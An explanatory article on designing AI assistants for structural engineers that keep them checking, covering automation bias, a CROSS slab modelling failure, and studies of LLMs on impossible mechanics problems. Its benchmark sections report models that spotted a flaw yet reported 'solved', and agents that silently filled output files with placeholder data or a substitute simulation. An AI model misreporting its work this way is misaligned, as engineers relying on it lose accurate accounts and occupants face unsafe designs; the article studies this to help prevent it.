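# Designing AI tools that keep engineers checking and reasoning

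## Engineering judgement and over-reliance on computed results

An AI assistant for engineers is a program that drafts part of an engineer's work, such as a calculation, a structural model or a report. Many recent assistants contain a large language model (LLM), an AI system that is trained to produce text and can also write code and operate other software. The engineer who signs the work remains responsible for it, even if an assistant drafted it. A good assistant therefore has to produce good drafts and help the engineer notice when a draft is wrong.

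Engineers already use AI for varied tasks. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2025) reported that a California engineering firm used it to check detailed 3D models of a utility's power structures for code compliance, structural integrity and loading, which cut modelling time by up to 75% and avoided unnecessary pole replacements. Civil engineers also use AI to study large sites (ASCE, *How AI helps civil engineers analyze large land parcels*, 2026). The software company Graitec (2026) has built an assistant into its structural analysis program and promises in a press release that it will make work faster and less repetitive. Prevatt (2026) writes in *AI Use in Structural Engineering Practice, and the Preservation of Engineering Judgment* that talk of automation in structural engineering centres on load calculations, connection design checks and code compliance, because these tasks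 already have a clear structure.

It is unclear how many engineers use such tools. ASCE (2025) reported a survey of 1,000 architecture, engineering and construction professionals by Bluebeam, which sells software to the industry. Only 27% used AI in their operations, though 94% of those users expected to use it more in 2026. ASCE also reported a survey of the infrastructure sector in which nearly all respondents had adopted AI for some operations or were trying it out. Some of the gap probably comes from the wording, since a firm testing one tool counts as a "yes" in the infrastructure survey but may not in Bluebeam's.

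### What engineering judgement is

Engineering judgement means reaching a defensible decision from incomplete information, which includes deciding whether a calculation represents the real situation. In *What's the role of engineering judgement in the age of AI?*, an essay for the Institution of Civil Engineers (ICE), Rustell (2026) gives the example of a geotechnical engineer reviewing a retaining wall designed by an AI system. The calculations are correct and the design passes its code checks, but she does not like the look of the ground in the site photographs. She has decades of experience with London Clay and remembers a similar site where an undocumented service trench had altered the drainage. She asks for more boreholes, which reveal a perched water table (groundwater that sits on a poorly draining layer, above the main water table) that the original investigation had missed. Water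 behind a retaining wall pushes on it, so a calculation that omits the water can be arithmetically correct and still produce an unsafe wall.

Rustell, who founded and runs the AI company Inframatic, offers the story as an illustration and doesn't name a site or date. He proposes a division of work that suits a seller of AI tools. AI searches old reports, cross-references standards and checks calculations for consistency, while the engineer has more time to think and keeps the judgement. He argues that AI cannot take over this judgement because of the nature of the task, not because the technology is immature. The story does not establish that, since a system with access to the photographs and to records of nearby sites might also have recommended boreholes. It is still a good example because the danger came from a ground condition that was not represented in the design's numbers.

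Prevatt, a professor of civil engineering at the University of Florida, has no such product to sell, and he gives instinct a smaller role. He sees judgement as more than quick decisions or pattern recognition, and thinks it forms when engineers carry responsibility for a project and stay with it long enough to see site conditions depart from their assumptions. Both men worry about deskilling, which is losing a skill, or never acquiring it, because a machine does the work that exercises it. Prevatt argues from experience and offers no measurements. In his view, codes and software had been reducing the room for judgement for decades before LLMs arrived, and AI continues that trend.

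### A slab with half its reinforcement

Borthwick, Carpenter and Clarke argued in 2013 that civil engineers must understand a computer model's scientific basis and numerical limits before applying its results. A concrete floor in a large British house shows what can happen when engineers do not.

The case comes from CROSS (Collaborative Reporting for Safer Structures), a scheme through which professionals report safety concerns in confidence. An anonymous reporter describes the fault in CROSS's *Unconservative design of flat slab* (Report 886). In *What we're learning from CROSS*, Livesey (2025), CROSS's head of operations, explains why the house needed the slab. Its walls did not line up from one floor to the next, so the first floor had to be a transfer slab, which carries the load of a wall sideways to supports that are not directly beneath it. The wall on top of the slab was loadbearing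 blockwork.

The designers used finite element programs. These are solvers, meaning conventional software that computes a result by fixed rules; a finite element program divides a structure into small pieces and solves equations for how the pieces deform together. The error went through five steps:

1. The designers entered the blockwork wall in a 3D program as a concrete shell, a continuous sheet of concrete. Livesey says they did so to save time. A row of separate pin-ended columns would have been more realistic, because such columns pass load straight down and cannot bridge a gap.
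2. They exported the slab to a 2D program to check its deflection and reinforcement. The export turned the wall into a line element of equivalent stiffness.
3. In the 2D program, that line acted as a very stiff beam, as deep as the wall was high.
4. The imaginary beam propped up the slab, so the program underestimated both the long-term deflection and the steel that the slab needed.
5. The builders followed the design. The finished slab had around 50% of the reinforcement it needed for strength (Livesey says less than half).

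The third step did so much damage because bending stiffness grows with the cube of depth. For a rectangular section of width *b* and depth *d*, it is proportional to *bd*³/12. For example, a wall 2.4 m high on a slab 0.2 m thick is 12 times as deep as the slab. If both are concrete, a strip of wall is 12³ = 1,728 times as stiff as a strip of slab of the same width. Real blockwork cannot work as a beam like that, because its mortar joints have very little strength in tension.

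Cracks in the blockwork revealed the fault when the slab was about to receive a 75 mm screed, a finishing layer that would have added to the load. The slab needed temporary props, and later a heavy steel beam under the wall, which meant taking down ceilings and diverting services.

Simple checks would have exposed the error. CROSS's expert panel points out that the wall was in the model, so a quick look at its stresses would have shown values that made no sense for masonry. The reporter recommends that the checker see an extruded view of the 2D model, which draws each line as a solid with its true depth. In that view, the wall would have appeared as an unintended storey-high beam.

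A hand calculation would have helped as well. For a strip of slab with span *L* that rests freely on a support at each end and carries a wall load of *w* per metre, the largest bending moment is *wL*²/8. This is a crude estimate for a slab that spans in two directions, but the error in the steel was about a factor of two, large enough for a crude estimate to help reveal it. Livesey's list of what was missing also includes an independent review of the model and experienced oversight of the final drawings. The panel found it disturbing that nobody in the office or on site had thought the reinforcement looked odd.

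CROSS's *Unconservative design of flat slab due to software modelling issues* (2024) reprints the report four years after it first appeared, so it and Livesey's account concern the same slab. Other buildings have had related faults. In CROSS's *Further example of incorrect finite element modelling*, a checker found that masonry walls in a full-building model were almost fully connected to the concrete slabs. The checker tried workarounds in several programs. Releasing the connections was possible but fiddly, and softening the wall material would have had limited effect because the wall is so stiff. CROSS advises modelling masonry walls only as loads in all but exceptional cases, a stricter approach than the pin-ended columns of Report 886.

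In CROSS's Report 1301, engineers took column reactions from a finite element model and put them into spreadsheets meant for uniformly loaded slabs. They underestimated the shear near the columns, where a slab can fail with little or no warning. Reports to CROSS can't be used to work out how often such errors happen, because reporting is voluntary and nobody counts the models that were fine.

### Verification and modelling error

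Nothing in Report 886 suggests that either program got its arithmetic wrong. Both solved the problem the designers had given them. Verification means checking that an output is correct for the problem as stated, and the slab design could have passed that check. Its fault was a modelling error, meaning that the calculation was correct but the model did not represent the real structure. *Verification and Validation*, guidance from the engineering simulation association NAFEMS, pairs verification with validation, which compares a model with physical evidence.

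Software also gets calculations wrong. CROSS's *Incorrect steel section properties in structural analysis software* (2026) describes a program that contained wrong data for a steel section. An engineer could model a building correctly in such a program and still get a wrong answer. ICE's *20 safety lessons from 20 years of CROSS-UK* (2026) includes a similar case from 2016, in which a building control officer spotted a recurring calculation error caused by a flaw in design software. Checking results in a second program with its own data and code has a good chance of exposing faults like these. It would not have exposed the problem with the slab, because a second solver with the same concrete wall in its model would have produced the same result.

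More numerical care does not correct a modelling error. Analysts often refine the mesh, the division of a structure into small pieces, until the answer stops changing. NAFEMS's *Commercial analysis validation* warns that a well-refined mesh is not thorough validation on its own, and asks for evidence that the analyst has considered the possible errors in each modelling assumption. Sometimes a look at the drawing is enough to reveal the error. Livesey, in *Safety Report Examples*, describes a brick retaining wall that the designer had modelled as a panel 4.5 m long, fully fixed on three sides. The design put movement joints (deliberate gaps) every 4.5 m, so the panel's two fixed ends would be at gaps, which could not provide the support the model assumed.

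This matters for AI because much of the work that engineers now hand to assistants is verification. An assistant could have checked the slab's calculations for consistency and compared the results with the design code without a mistake, and still have passed the slab. Rustell's retaining wall had passed checks of that kind. Assistants that build the model add another risk. In the slab case, somebody chose a shell over columns and could have remembered doing so, but when the software makes that choice, the engineer may never learn that there was one.

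### Over-reliance and automation bias

Over-reliance means accepting an AI output that is wrong, or delegating to the AI a task it should not have. Under-reliance means rejecting or redoing an output that is right. An engineer who recalculates every load by hand after a sound tool has calculated it loses the time the tool was supposed to save. Designers have to guard against both. If a tool put a warning on every line, it might reduce over-reliance only by making engineers distrust everything, or they might stop reading the warnings.

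Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. It can lead to errors of commission, where someone acts on wrong machine advice, and errors of omission, where someone misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. Something like both happened with the slab. The designers acted on a reinforcement figure that was too low, and nobody caught the impossible stresses in the wall. A program would at best have tested those stresses against the strength of concrete.

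It is unclear whether automation bias caused those errors. Livesey says the designers were in a hurry, and they may not have known how masonry behaves. In a separate case, described in Building Engineer's *Concern over construction sequence of concrete frame*, the reporter blamed inexperience, weak internal checking and over-reliance on software. Experiments can at least partly separate these causes, which an incident report cannot do.

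The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence. Older research in aviation and monitoring tasks found both kinds of error with non-AI automated systems. Studies have since found automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. In one randomised experiment, 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. The result about attitudes is presumably a correlation, since people would have had these attitudes before the experiment.

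The result about effort is more useful to a tool designer, who can change how much work a correction takes. It also suggests that designers should consider how much time and effort a person needs to check an output, though correcting a known error is different from looking for an unknown one. Annotation is also very different from structural design. Engineers have professional training and could lose their licences, which might make them more careful, but they also have deadlines and far longer outputs to check.

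Bengio and colleagues report that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is. They list possible remedies, including giving users accurate expectations of a system's performance and making them think slowly and deliberately so that they do not anchor on the first suggestion. They caution that how well such measures work depends heavily on context. People often delegate work to AI because it is convenient, so measures that remove the convenience work against users' incentives. Long-term studies are scarce, and researchers have little access to data on how people use these systems.

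The interface is the part that a tool's designer controls. In the slab case, the evidence was already available in the computer: the stresses in the wall and the depth of the line element. An assistant working on the same job could show the engineer both, or leave them in a file that nobody opens and produce a tidy calculation report. Which features of a tool make an engineer more likely to notice a fault?

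## What current AI models get right and wrong in engineering problems

The faults engineers need to notice in AI models' work have changed quickly. In 2025 the Institution of Structural Engineers still advised that LLMs cannot calculate reliably. The strongest models of late 2026 calculate very well, at least on textbook problems that come with complete data.

The most detailed evidence comes from an October 2026 preprint (a paper that has not yet passed peer review), *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026). Yang and Wang gave 13 models 52 standard mechanics problems on topics such as the buckling of a heated column and the fatigue of a notched shaft. They took the problems from the hardest tenth of a pool of 1,280, which they had ranked without looking at any model's answers. Anthropic's Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra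 solved all 52, and seven other models solved at least 45.

The other two models did badly. Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 solved 13, and gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, solved 11. An engineer who doesn't know which model an assistant runs therefore can't assume the assistant's arithmetic is sound.

### Thirty problems and their impossible twins

Yang and Wang mainly wanted to know whether a model that can solve a problem also objects when the problem makes no physical sense. They wrote 30 pairs of harder problems. The two versions in a pair ask for the same quantities and differ in one value or assumption. One version is valid, and the other describes something that cannot happen. There are six pairs for each of five situations, with these flaws:

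- a two-span beam carries more than the load at which it collapses
- a gauge shows the end of a beam moving down when it must lift off its bed
- a curved strip, described as a switch that snaps from one shape to another, is too shallow to snap
- a turbine disk spins faster than the speed at which it bursts
- a disk shrunk onto a shaft is still "tight" after a spin test that would have loosened it

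Answer keys are a weak point of many AI tests. Yang and Wang cite an audit that revised almost half the items in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. They checked their own keys with two independent solvers, which had to agree to one part in a million. They also used the solvers to show that each flawed version was impossible. For three of the five situations, they also ran checks in OpenSees, a separate structural analysis program.

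Fourteen models then answered both versions of every pair, without tools or any warning that a problem might be flawed. Each reply had to end with a status of "solved" or "cannot solve". Yang and Wang counted a reply as a rejection if its status was "cannot solve" or if it withheld a required answer. They chose this measure because software that passes results from one step to the next may read only the status.

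Three recent models (Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5) together failed to reject 12 of the 90 impossible problems they received. In all 12 replies the model stated the flaw, but in 11 it then answered a corrected problem and still reported "solved".

### A beam that lifts off its bed

Eight of those 12 misses concern the beam and its gauge. In one of these problems, a 7.8 m beam lies on a bed that can push up on it but cannot hold it down. It carries loads of 130 kN and 510 kN at 3.7 m and 6.2 m from its left end, respectively.

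A rough hand calculation is enough to show that the heavy load near the right end tips the beam. The loads total 640 kN, and their resultant acts (130 × 3.7 + 510 × 6.2)/640 = 5.69 m from the left end. A rigid beam on such a bed stays in contact along its whole length only if the resultant falls within the middle third, here between 2.6 m and 5.2 m. It falls outside that range, so the left end lifts.

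A real beam also bends. The full calculation solves

*EI* d⁴*w*/d*x*⁴ + *k* *w* *H*(*w*) = *p*

where *w* is the downward deflection at distance *x* along the beam, *EI* is the bending stiffness, *k* is the stiffness of the bed and *p* is the load. The factor *H*(*w*) equals 1 where the beam presses into the bed and 0 where it has lifted, which stops the bed from pulling. In the solution, the left 2.15 m of the beam is off the bed and its end is 3.49 mm up.

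The valid version of the problem gives a gauge reading of 3.49 mm upward at the left end. The impossible version gives 2.84 mm downward, and nothing else differs. Yang and Wang print four replies to the impossible version:

- GPT-6-Astra reported "cannot solve" and gave the contradiction as its reason.
- Fable 5.1 wrote that the reading "is inconsistent with the stated no-tension Winkler model" (a Winkler bed behaves like a row of separate springs). It then set the reading aside, returned the lift-off solution and reported "solved".
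- Sonnet 5, an older model, wrote that the reading "directly confirms the left end remains in contact", and returned numbers for a beam that touches the bed all along.
- Haiku 4.5 took the reading as the true displacement and built its answer on it.

Fable 5.1's reply is partly reasonable, since people misread gauges and an engineer might also calculate the lift-off solution and add a note. But a downward reading could equally mean that the model of the beam is wrong, for example because a bolt holds the end down. Fable 5.1 kept the model and dropped the physical evidence against it, a choice the engineer should make.

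An engineer who reads the whole reply can at least see that choice, but the status alone shows only a solved problem with numbers attached. In six of the 11 corrected answers, the correction also appeared in a short "reason" field next to the status, while in the other five it appeared only in the prose.

The twelfth miss was worse because Opus 5 calculated a number that doesn't describe any possible state of a two-span beam. It wrote that the load exceeded the beam's collapse load, but then combined the bending moments at collapse with the higher load, which the beam could never reach.

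The claim that these replies stated the flaw rests on labels from AI raters. GPT-6-Sol and Sonnet 5.5 labelled the replies without knowing which model had written them, and GPT-6-Astra settled their disagreements. All three were also among the 14 models tested, and no human expert checked the labels. The raters agreed closely, but two AI models can make the same mistakes. The finding that 11 replies answered a corrected problem is better supported, because Yang and Wang also compared the returned numbers with the solvers' results.

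### Solving against rejecting

The table gives each model's scores in Yang and Wang's first round of tests. The second column covers 25 additional valid problems from the same five situations. The last column covers 20 standard problems with a defective premise, such as missing or contradictory data.

| Model | Valid problems solved (of 25) | Impossible problems rejected (of 30) | Valid twins wrongly rejected (of 30) | Defective standard problems rejected (of 20) |
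|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 25 | 30 | 0 | 16 |
| Opus 5.5 | 23 | 30 | 0 | 18 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 22 | 30 | 0 | 13 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 23 | 29 | 0 | 13 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 24 | 28 | 0 | 15 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16 | 28 | 1 | 13 |
| Fable 5.1 | 23 | 27 | 0 | 14 |
| Opus 5 | 25 | 23 | 0 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15 | 22 | 3 | not run |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 17 | 20 | 4 | 12 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | 10 | 14 | 7 |
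| Opus 4.8 | 19 | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| Sonnet 5 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

Models that solve more valid problems generally also reject more impossible ones, with some large exceptions. GPT-5.5 solved 16 of the 25 valid problems and rejected 28 of the 30 impossible ones. Opus 4.8 solved 19 but rejected only 7, so a buyer who compared the two only on problems solved would choose the model that accepts most impossible problems.

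A high rejection count can also mislead, because a model may reject impossible problems without finding the flaw in them. gpt-oss-120b rejected 10 impossible problems and 14 valid ones, each time only on the grounds that the calculation was too hard to do by hand. The other 13 models identified the actual flaw in 275 of their 279 rejections.

Three models rejected all 30 impossible problems and none of the valid twins, so LLMs can tell the two apart. The same three rejected only 18, 16 and 13 of the 20 defective standard problems, though the flaws are of different kinds, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable. The seven models that solved at least 22 of the 25 harder problems failed to reject 43 defective standard problems between them, and in 25 of those cases the reply neither checked nor mentioned the flaw. Noticing the flaw but still calling the problem solved was more typical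 of these models' failures on the harder problems than on the standard ones.

Opus 5 was also much less consistent at rejecting impossible problems than at solving their valid twins. It rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the 30 impossible problems in three runs. When Yang and Wang tested it again a day or so later with the same prompts, it rejected 12, but it still solved 28 of the 30 valid twins, compared with 29 before. They could not tell whether Anthropic had changed the model behind the service or the model varies that much. Either way, a tool maker who tests for this once, before release, may get a result that doesn't last.

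### Changing the status a model can report

In that second round, Yang and Wang also changed the form that the model had to fill in. They replaced the status "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason. The prompt still gave no instruction to check the problem. The table compares the two forms.

| Model | Impossible problems rejected | Valid twins solved | Pairs with both right |
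|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 12 → 30 of 30 | 28 → 30 | 12 → 30 |
| Opus 4.8 | 9 → 30 of 30 | 24 → 19 | 8 → 19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 27 → 30 of 30 | 29 → 25 | 26 → 25 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0 → 15 of 16 | 11 → 7 | 0 → 7 |

Sonnet 5 has fewer pairs because a usage limit cut its run short. Rejection rose in all four models, and the rise was too large to attribute to chance in all but Sonnet 5.5. But with the new form, three models solved fewer valid problems, and Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 each rejected two valid problems that they had accepted under the old form.

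The change only helped Opus 5, but it made Sonnet 5.5 slightly worse. Designers can't predict which will happen, so they have to test the form on both valid and flawed problems. It isn't clear why the form works. It may let a model report flaws it has already found, or a list of defect types may prompt the model to look for them. The second explanation is probably at least partly right, because Opus 4.8 had not mentioned the flaw in most of its earlier misses. The comparison covers only Anthropic models and one wording of each form.

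### Accepting a load 30% past collapse

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, ruled out poor calculation as the explanation for these misses when the violations were large. It could in principle explain some misses, since a model that miscalculates the collapse load can't detect that a given load exceeds it. Their follow-up, from later in October, tested 12 models on two of the five situations, the two-span beam and the spinning disk. It set each load or speed at a known margin from the limit, *m* = *d*/*c* − 1, where *c* is the limit and *d* is the stated value.

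In one problem, the beam collapses at 1.701 times its reference load and the stated load is 2.211 times, so *m*, the excess over the collapse load, is about 30%. The problem asks for four quantities, three of which do not depend on the stated load and still have valid answers. The fourth, the bending moment left in the beam after the stated load is removed, has no value because the beam would have collapsed first. Opus 5's reply stated that the load exceeded the collapse load, gave the moment for the collapse load instead, and reported "solved".

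Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected only 1, 0 and 2 of 20 impossible beams, respectively. When asked separately for the limits, they calculated them with a typical error of at most 0.014%. They could also judge feasibility when asked only about that. On a new set of problems, Opus 5 accepted 21 of 40 impossible designs when it had to give a full answer. When asked only whether the beam or disk could reach the stated load or speed, it rejected all 40 and rejected no valid designs. Gemini 3.8 Flash also rejected all 20 of its impossible beams when asked only about feasibility.

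Yang and Wang suggest that an assistant should ask the model whether a problem is feasible, as a separate question, before asking for the full answer. They have not tested this in a working tool. Being able to run calculations in Python made no detectable difference to the two models given access to it. Opus 5 accepted 28 impossible problems when it had Python, and in 22 of them its own code had printed a limit below the stated value.

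One objection to the beam results is that each span has a different cross-section, and the problem text doesn't say which one governs at the middle support. Standard theory requires the weaker one, and both solvers used it. With the stronger section, 14 of the 20 impossible beams become possible. As with the slab in CROSS's Report 886, a second solver can't reveal an assumption that both solvers share. But the ambiguity explains only part of the problem. When Yang and Wang reran the beams with the rule spelled out, Opus 5 rejected 5 of 20, and 13 of the 15 replies that accepted the load still stated that the beam could not carry it.

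The newest models did far better. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol rejected all 70 impossible beams and disks in the main tests, and GPT-6-Astra rejected 69. Failures to reject impossible problems of this kind may soon become rare. But these problems are short texts that contain everything the model needs, and engineers rarely have such short, complete descriptions to work from.

### Drawings

Much of what an engineer needs to know is in drawings, which current models read less well than text. *AEC-Bench* (Mankodiya, Gallik and colleagues, March 2026) contains 196 tasks on real construction drawings and related documents. Most of the team works at Nomic, which makes AI tools for such documents. For many of the tasks, experts planted known faults, called seeded errors, to test whether a reviewer finds them.

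In one task, four models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6) had to check whether each callout, a short label with a line pointing to part of the drawing, described the right element. They scored close to 100% when the text alone revealed the fault, but averaged 5% when they had to follow the line across the drawing. There were only 12 such faults, and all four models now have successors.

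The models scored lowest on reviewing submittals, the documents in which a contractor proposes products or materials for approval. None scored above 23.1 out of 100, partly because the models reported many problems that did not exist. Mankodiya and colleagues note that this task needs professional judgement and that reviewers may disagree about the right answer.

Models show a similar gap on diagrams of machinery. In *Enginuity* (2026), a June test using diagrams from US military service manuals, they found 61% to 87% of the labelled parts, but another AI model gave them only 2.6 to 3.2 out of 5 for reasoning about the diagrams. Newer tests exist, such as *CivilCADBench* (2026), which covers both reading and designing civil engineering drawings, so these figures are best read as describing the first half of 2026.

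### From arithmetic to premises, context and reporting

AI models keep getting better at calculation. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026), an August study that had open-weight models build mechanical simulation models, found that larger and newer models still do better. Models are also good at finding wrong steps in someone else's calculation. In the first Yang and Wang study, Opus 4.8 found the seeded error in all 21 worked solutions it reviewed. But the same model often failed to recognize that a problem should be rejected before any calculation, rejecting only 6 of the 20 standard problems with a defective premise.

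Missing context causes another group of errors. Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Buildrix*, collected eight tasks that building engineers had already completed in real projects, such as calibrating a thermal model of a building. In a late-2026 pilot, they gave the tasks to AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step work with software tools) using six models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The agents scored an average of 27 out of 100 with the engineers' original requests, and 75 with structured requests that spelled out the inputs, required files and marking criteria.

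The LLM grader attributed 101 of the 120 failures on the original requests to unclear requirements. Many of these were not engineering errors. For example, some agents did reasonable work but delivered one combined file when the marking script required seven daily files. The low score therefore makes the engineering look worse than it was, but it also shows that a request may contain little of what the engineer wants. Writing the structured version took a median of 65 minutes.

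Across all eight tasks, agents given the structured request scored 78 on average, compared with 84 for the engineers. The agents took about 9 minutes per run, while the engineers reported spending 8 to 160 hours per task. The engineers' success rate was 100% by design, because Jiang and colleagues accepted a task only if the engineer's own result passed. The agents' success rate was 79%, so about one run in five failed even with clear instructions.

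Some of those failures were hard to see. One task required weather data from an online service, which some agents could not reach because their environment had no network access. In nine runs, the agents filled the files with placeholder values instead. The files passed the format checks and scored 50. In eight runs of another task, agents delivered results from a simplified substitute for the required building simulation. An engineer would need to know where the numbers in such a file came from, because rechecking the arithmetic would not reveal the fault.

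## Showing working that an engineer can check quickly

An assistant can print its working next to the answer so that an engineer can see where its numbers came from and catch errors. In many experiments, however, this did not help. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues reviewed earlier studies in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) and found that explanations usually left over-reliance unchanged or made it worse.

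In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) got a similar result when they asked 19 undergraduates to judge whether an LLM had answered competition-level maths problems correctly. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer, and 80.9% when they also saw the model's justification. Each student judged eight answers of each kind, so the difference is about four judgements out of 152. That is too small to show that the justifications did harm, but there is no sign that they helped.

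### Verification cost

Verification cost is the time and effort a person needs to check an output. Vasconcelos and colleagues think it explains many of the disappointing results. In their account, someone who receives an AI answer can accept it, do the task alone, or check the answer with the help of the explanation. People weigh the effort of each option against the benefit of being right, though not always consciously. If checking the explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, many people will accept the answer without checking. In one earlier experiment, people estimated the nutritional content of a meal from a photo, and the AI explained its own estimate by listing the ingredients. Checking the list was about as much work as making the estimate.

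Vasconcelos and colleagues don't give a formula, but a simple version of their idea would be that checking is worthwhile when

*c* < *pL*

where *c* is the cost of a check that would find an error, *p* is the probability that the output is wrong and *L* is the loss from accepting a wrong one. Better models reduce *p*. If an assistant's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, *c* has to fall tenfold for checking to remain equally worthwhile. *L* depends on who bears the loss. A floor that collapses costs its occupants more than it costs the reviewer, so a reviewer in a hurry may skip checks that are well worth doing.

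A tool designer can make an AI output easier to check by showing good working. The designer can also make blind acceptance harder through cognitive forcing, an interface step that makes the user think before accepting the output.

### Five experiments with mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account on 731 people recruited online. Participants saw a maze with four exits and had to say which one they could reach from the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. In some conditions it also showed a path through the maze as an explanation. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall. The researchers measured over-reliance as the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

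The first experiment (340 people) varied the size of the maze. Among people who saw only the suggestion, over-reliance was higher in medium mazes (25 × 25 squares) than in small ones (10 × 10). Drawing the path on the maze made no detectable difference to over-reliance at either size. In large mazes (50 × 50), it reduced over-reliance and made people more accurate. Following a drawn path takes much less work than solving a large maze alone.

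In the second experiment, 170 new participants were given the same path in written directions ("left, up, right" and so on). They accepted more wrong suggestions in medium and large mazes than people who had seen the drawn path. The written directions did no better than no explanation. This is probably the most useful result for someone designing a calculation report, because the two explanations contained the same information and differed only in how hard they were to check.

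The third experiment made the AI's mistakes even more obvious. For one group, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody in that group accepted a wrong suggestion. But the group had only 15 people and the experiment was exploratory.

The last two experiments tested the account's claims about benefits. In one, 114 people worked on large mazes for a bonus on each correct answer, and they accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was $0.50 than when it was $0.01. In the other, 76 people chose between a reward of 100 credits without an explanation and a smaller reward with one. They would give up about 17 credits more for a drawn path in a medium maze than in a small one, and about 19 credits more for a drawn path than for written directions.

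These results suggest that showing the working is most valuable for calculations that an engineer could not quickly redo, such as the analysis of a whole building frame. But the mazes were easier to check than most engineering work, because every wrong answer came with a fault that anyone could see, such as a line crossing a wall. A faulty calculation may have no step that looks wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues also caution that people may behave differently when the stakes are high.

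### Explanations that let people verify the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues more generally that an explanation helps someone make a decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. Fok and Weld classified 29 results from earlier experiments, and in 24 of them the explanation did not allow this. Most of those explanations showed which features had influenced the AI most, for example by highlighting words in a film review that the AI had classed as positive. Such highlights describe how the AI reached its answer but don't show whether the answer is right.

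Fok and Weld then looked at whether a person and an AI together did better than either alone. The pair did better in all five cases where the explanation allowed verification. The pair also did better in three of the other 24, but in those three the AI's answer and confidence score had worked without any explanation. The pattern is striking, though Fok and Weld already knew the results when they sorted the studies. One of the five successes is the maze study, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

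Fok and Weld compare a good explanation to the solution of a hard puzzle, which may take very long to find but is quick to check. They also point out that some explanations let a person verify only part of an answer. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a path drawn to one exit shows how far away it is, but the person still has to find the paths to the other two. They predict that drawing one path would not help much but drawing all three would.

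A load case is a set of loads that act on a structure together. Detailed working for the load case that an AI assistant identifies as the worst doesn't show that the others are less severe. A short table of results for every load case would at least let the engineer compare them and notice if one is missing.

### Source documents next to the answer

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) compared explanations with the evidence behind them. They showed 208 online workers eight claims, such as the claim that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. With each claim, participants saw an LLM's verdict of true or false and its certainty as a percentage. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and a third read neither. Everyone could open two source documents in the same window. Participants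 had five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

The explanations made no statistically significant difference to over-reliance. Participants accepted 39% of wrong verdicts with an explanation of the verdict, 32% with an explanation of the uncertainty and 36% with neither. But 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three opened none. In an earlier study that offered links to outside pages, people clicked on at least one link only 22–28% of the time. Warren and colleagues think people probably opened the documents more often because they were in the same window, although the tasks also differed in other ways.

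The study can't show how much the documents reduced over-reliance, because every group had them. Participants still accepted over a third of the wrong verdicts. They also complained that the documents did not name their publishers, and some treated statistics in a document as evidence that it was reliable. Engineers may be less easily swayed by statistics, but without a source they would have no better way to check them.

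### What checkable working contains

*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) presents a format in which users can check each step separately. Each step contains a goal, its premises and a partial result, with links to any earlier steps it uses. Clicking a value highlights everything it depends on. If a step is wrong, the user can correct it, and the LLM keeps the earlier steps and redoes the later ones. Users rated this format more useful and easier to use than ordinary step-by-step text, though this does not mean they would catch more errors.

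For a structural calculation, working that an engineer can check should contain:

- each input with its source, such as a drawing number or a test report. A source line might have revealed the placeholder weather data that AI agents used in one of the *Buildrix* tasks.
- the assumptions about how the real structure behaves. For the slab in CROSS's Report 886, this line would have read "blockwork wall modelled as continuous concrete".
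- clause and equation numbers, so that the engineer can look up a rule and see whether it applies
- each formula in symbols, and then with the numbers in place
- units for every quantity
- intermediate values, so that the engineer can trace a wrong result to one line
- every load case with its result, including those that did not govern the design

The assumptions deserve the most prominent place because stating them explicitly gives the engineer a chance to notice a modelling error. The other items mostly help with verification.

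### One beam in three formats

A 6 m beam rests freely on a support at each end. It carries a permanent load of 4 kN/m, such as the weight of the floor, and a variable load of 6 kN/m, such as people and furniture. The beam can resist a bending moment of 55 kNm. An assistant checks its strength but leaves out the load factors, which increase the loads in case the real ones are higher than expected. EN 1990, the European standard for the basis of structural design, gives factors of 1.35 for permanent loads and 1.5 for variable loads in a check like this.

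| Line | Assistant's working | Correct working |
|---|---|---|
| Span | 6 m | 6 m |
| Permanent load | 4 kN/m | 4 kN/m |
| Variable load | 6 kN/m | 6 kN/m |
| Load factors | 1.0 and 1.0 | 1.35 and 1.5 |
| Design load *w* | 4 + 6 = 10 kN/m | 1.35 × 4 + 1.5 × 6 = 14.4 kN/m |
| Bending moment *wL*²/8 | 10 × 6²/8 = 45 kNm | 14.4 × 6²/8 = 64.8 kNm |
| Moment capacity | 55 kNm | 55 kNm |
| Moment ÷ capacity | 82%, pass | 118%, fail |

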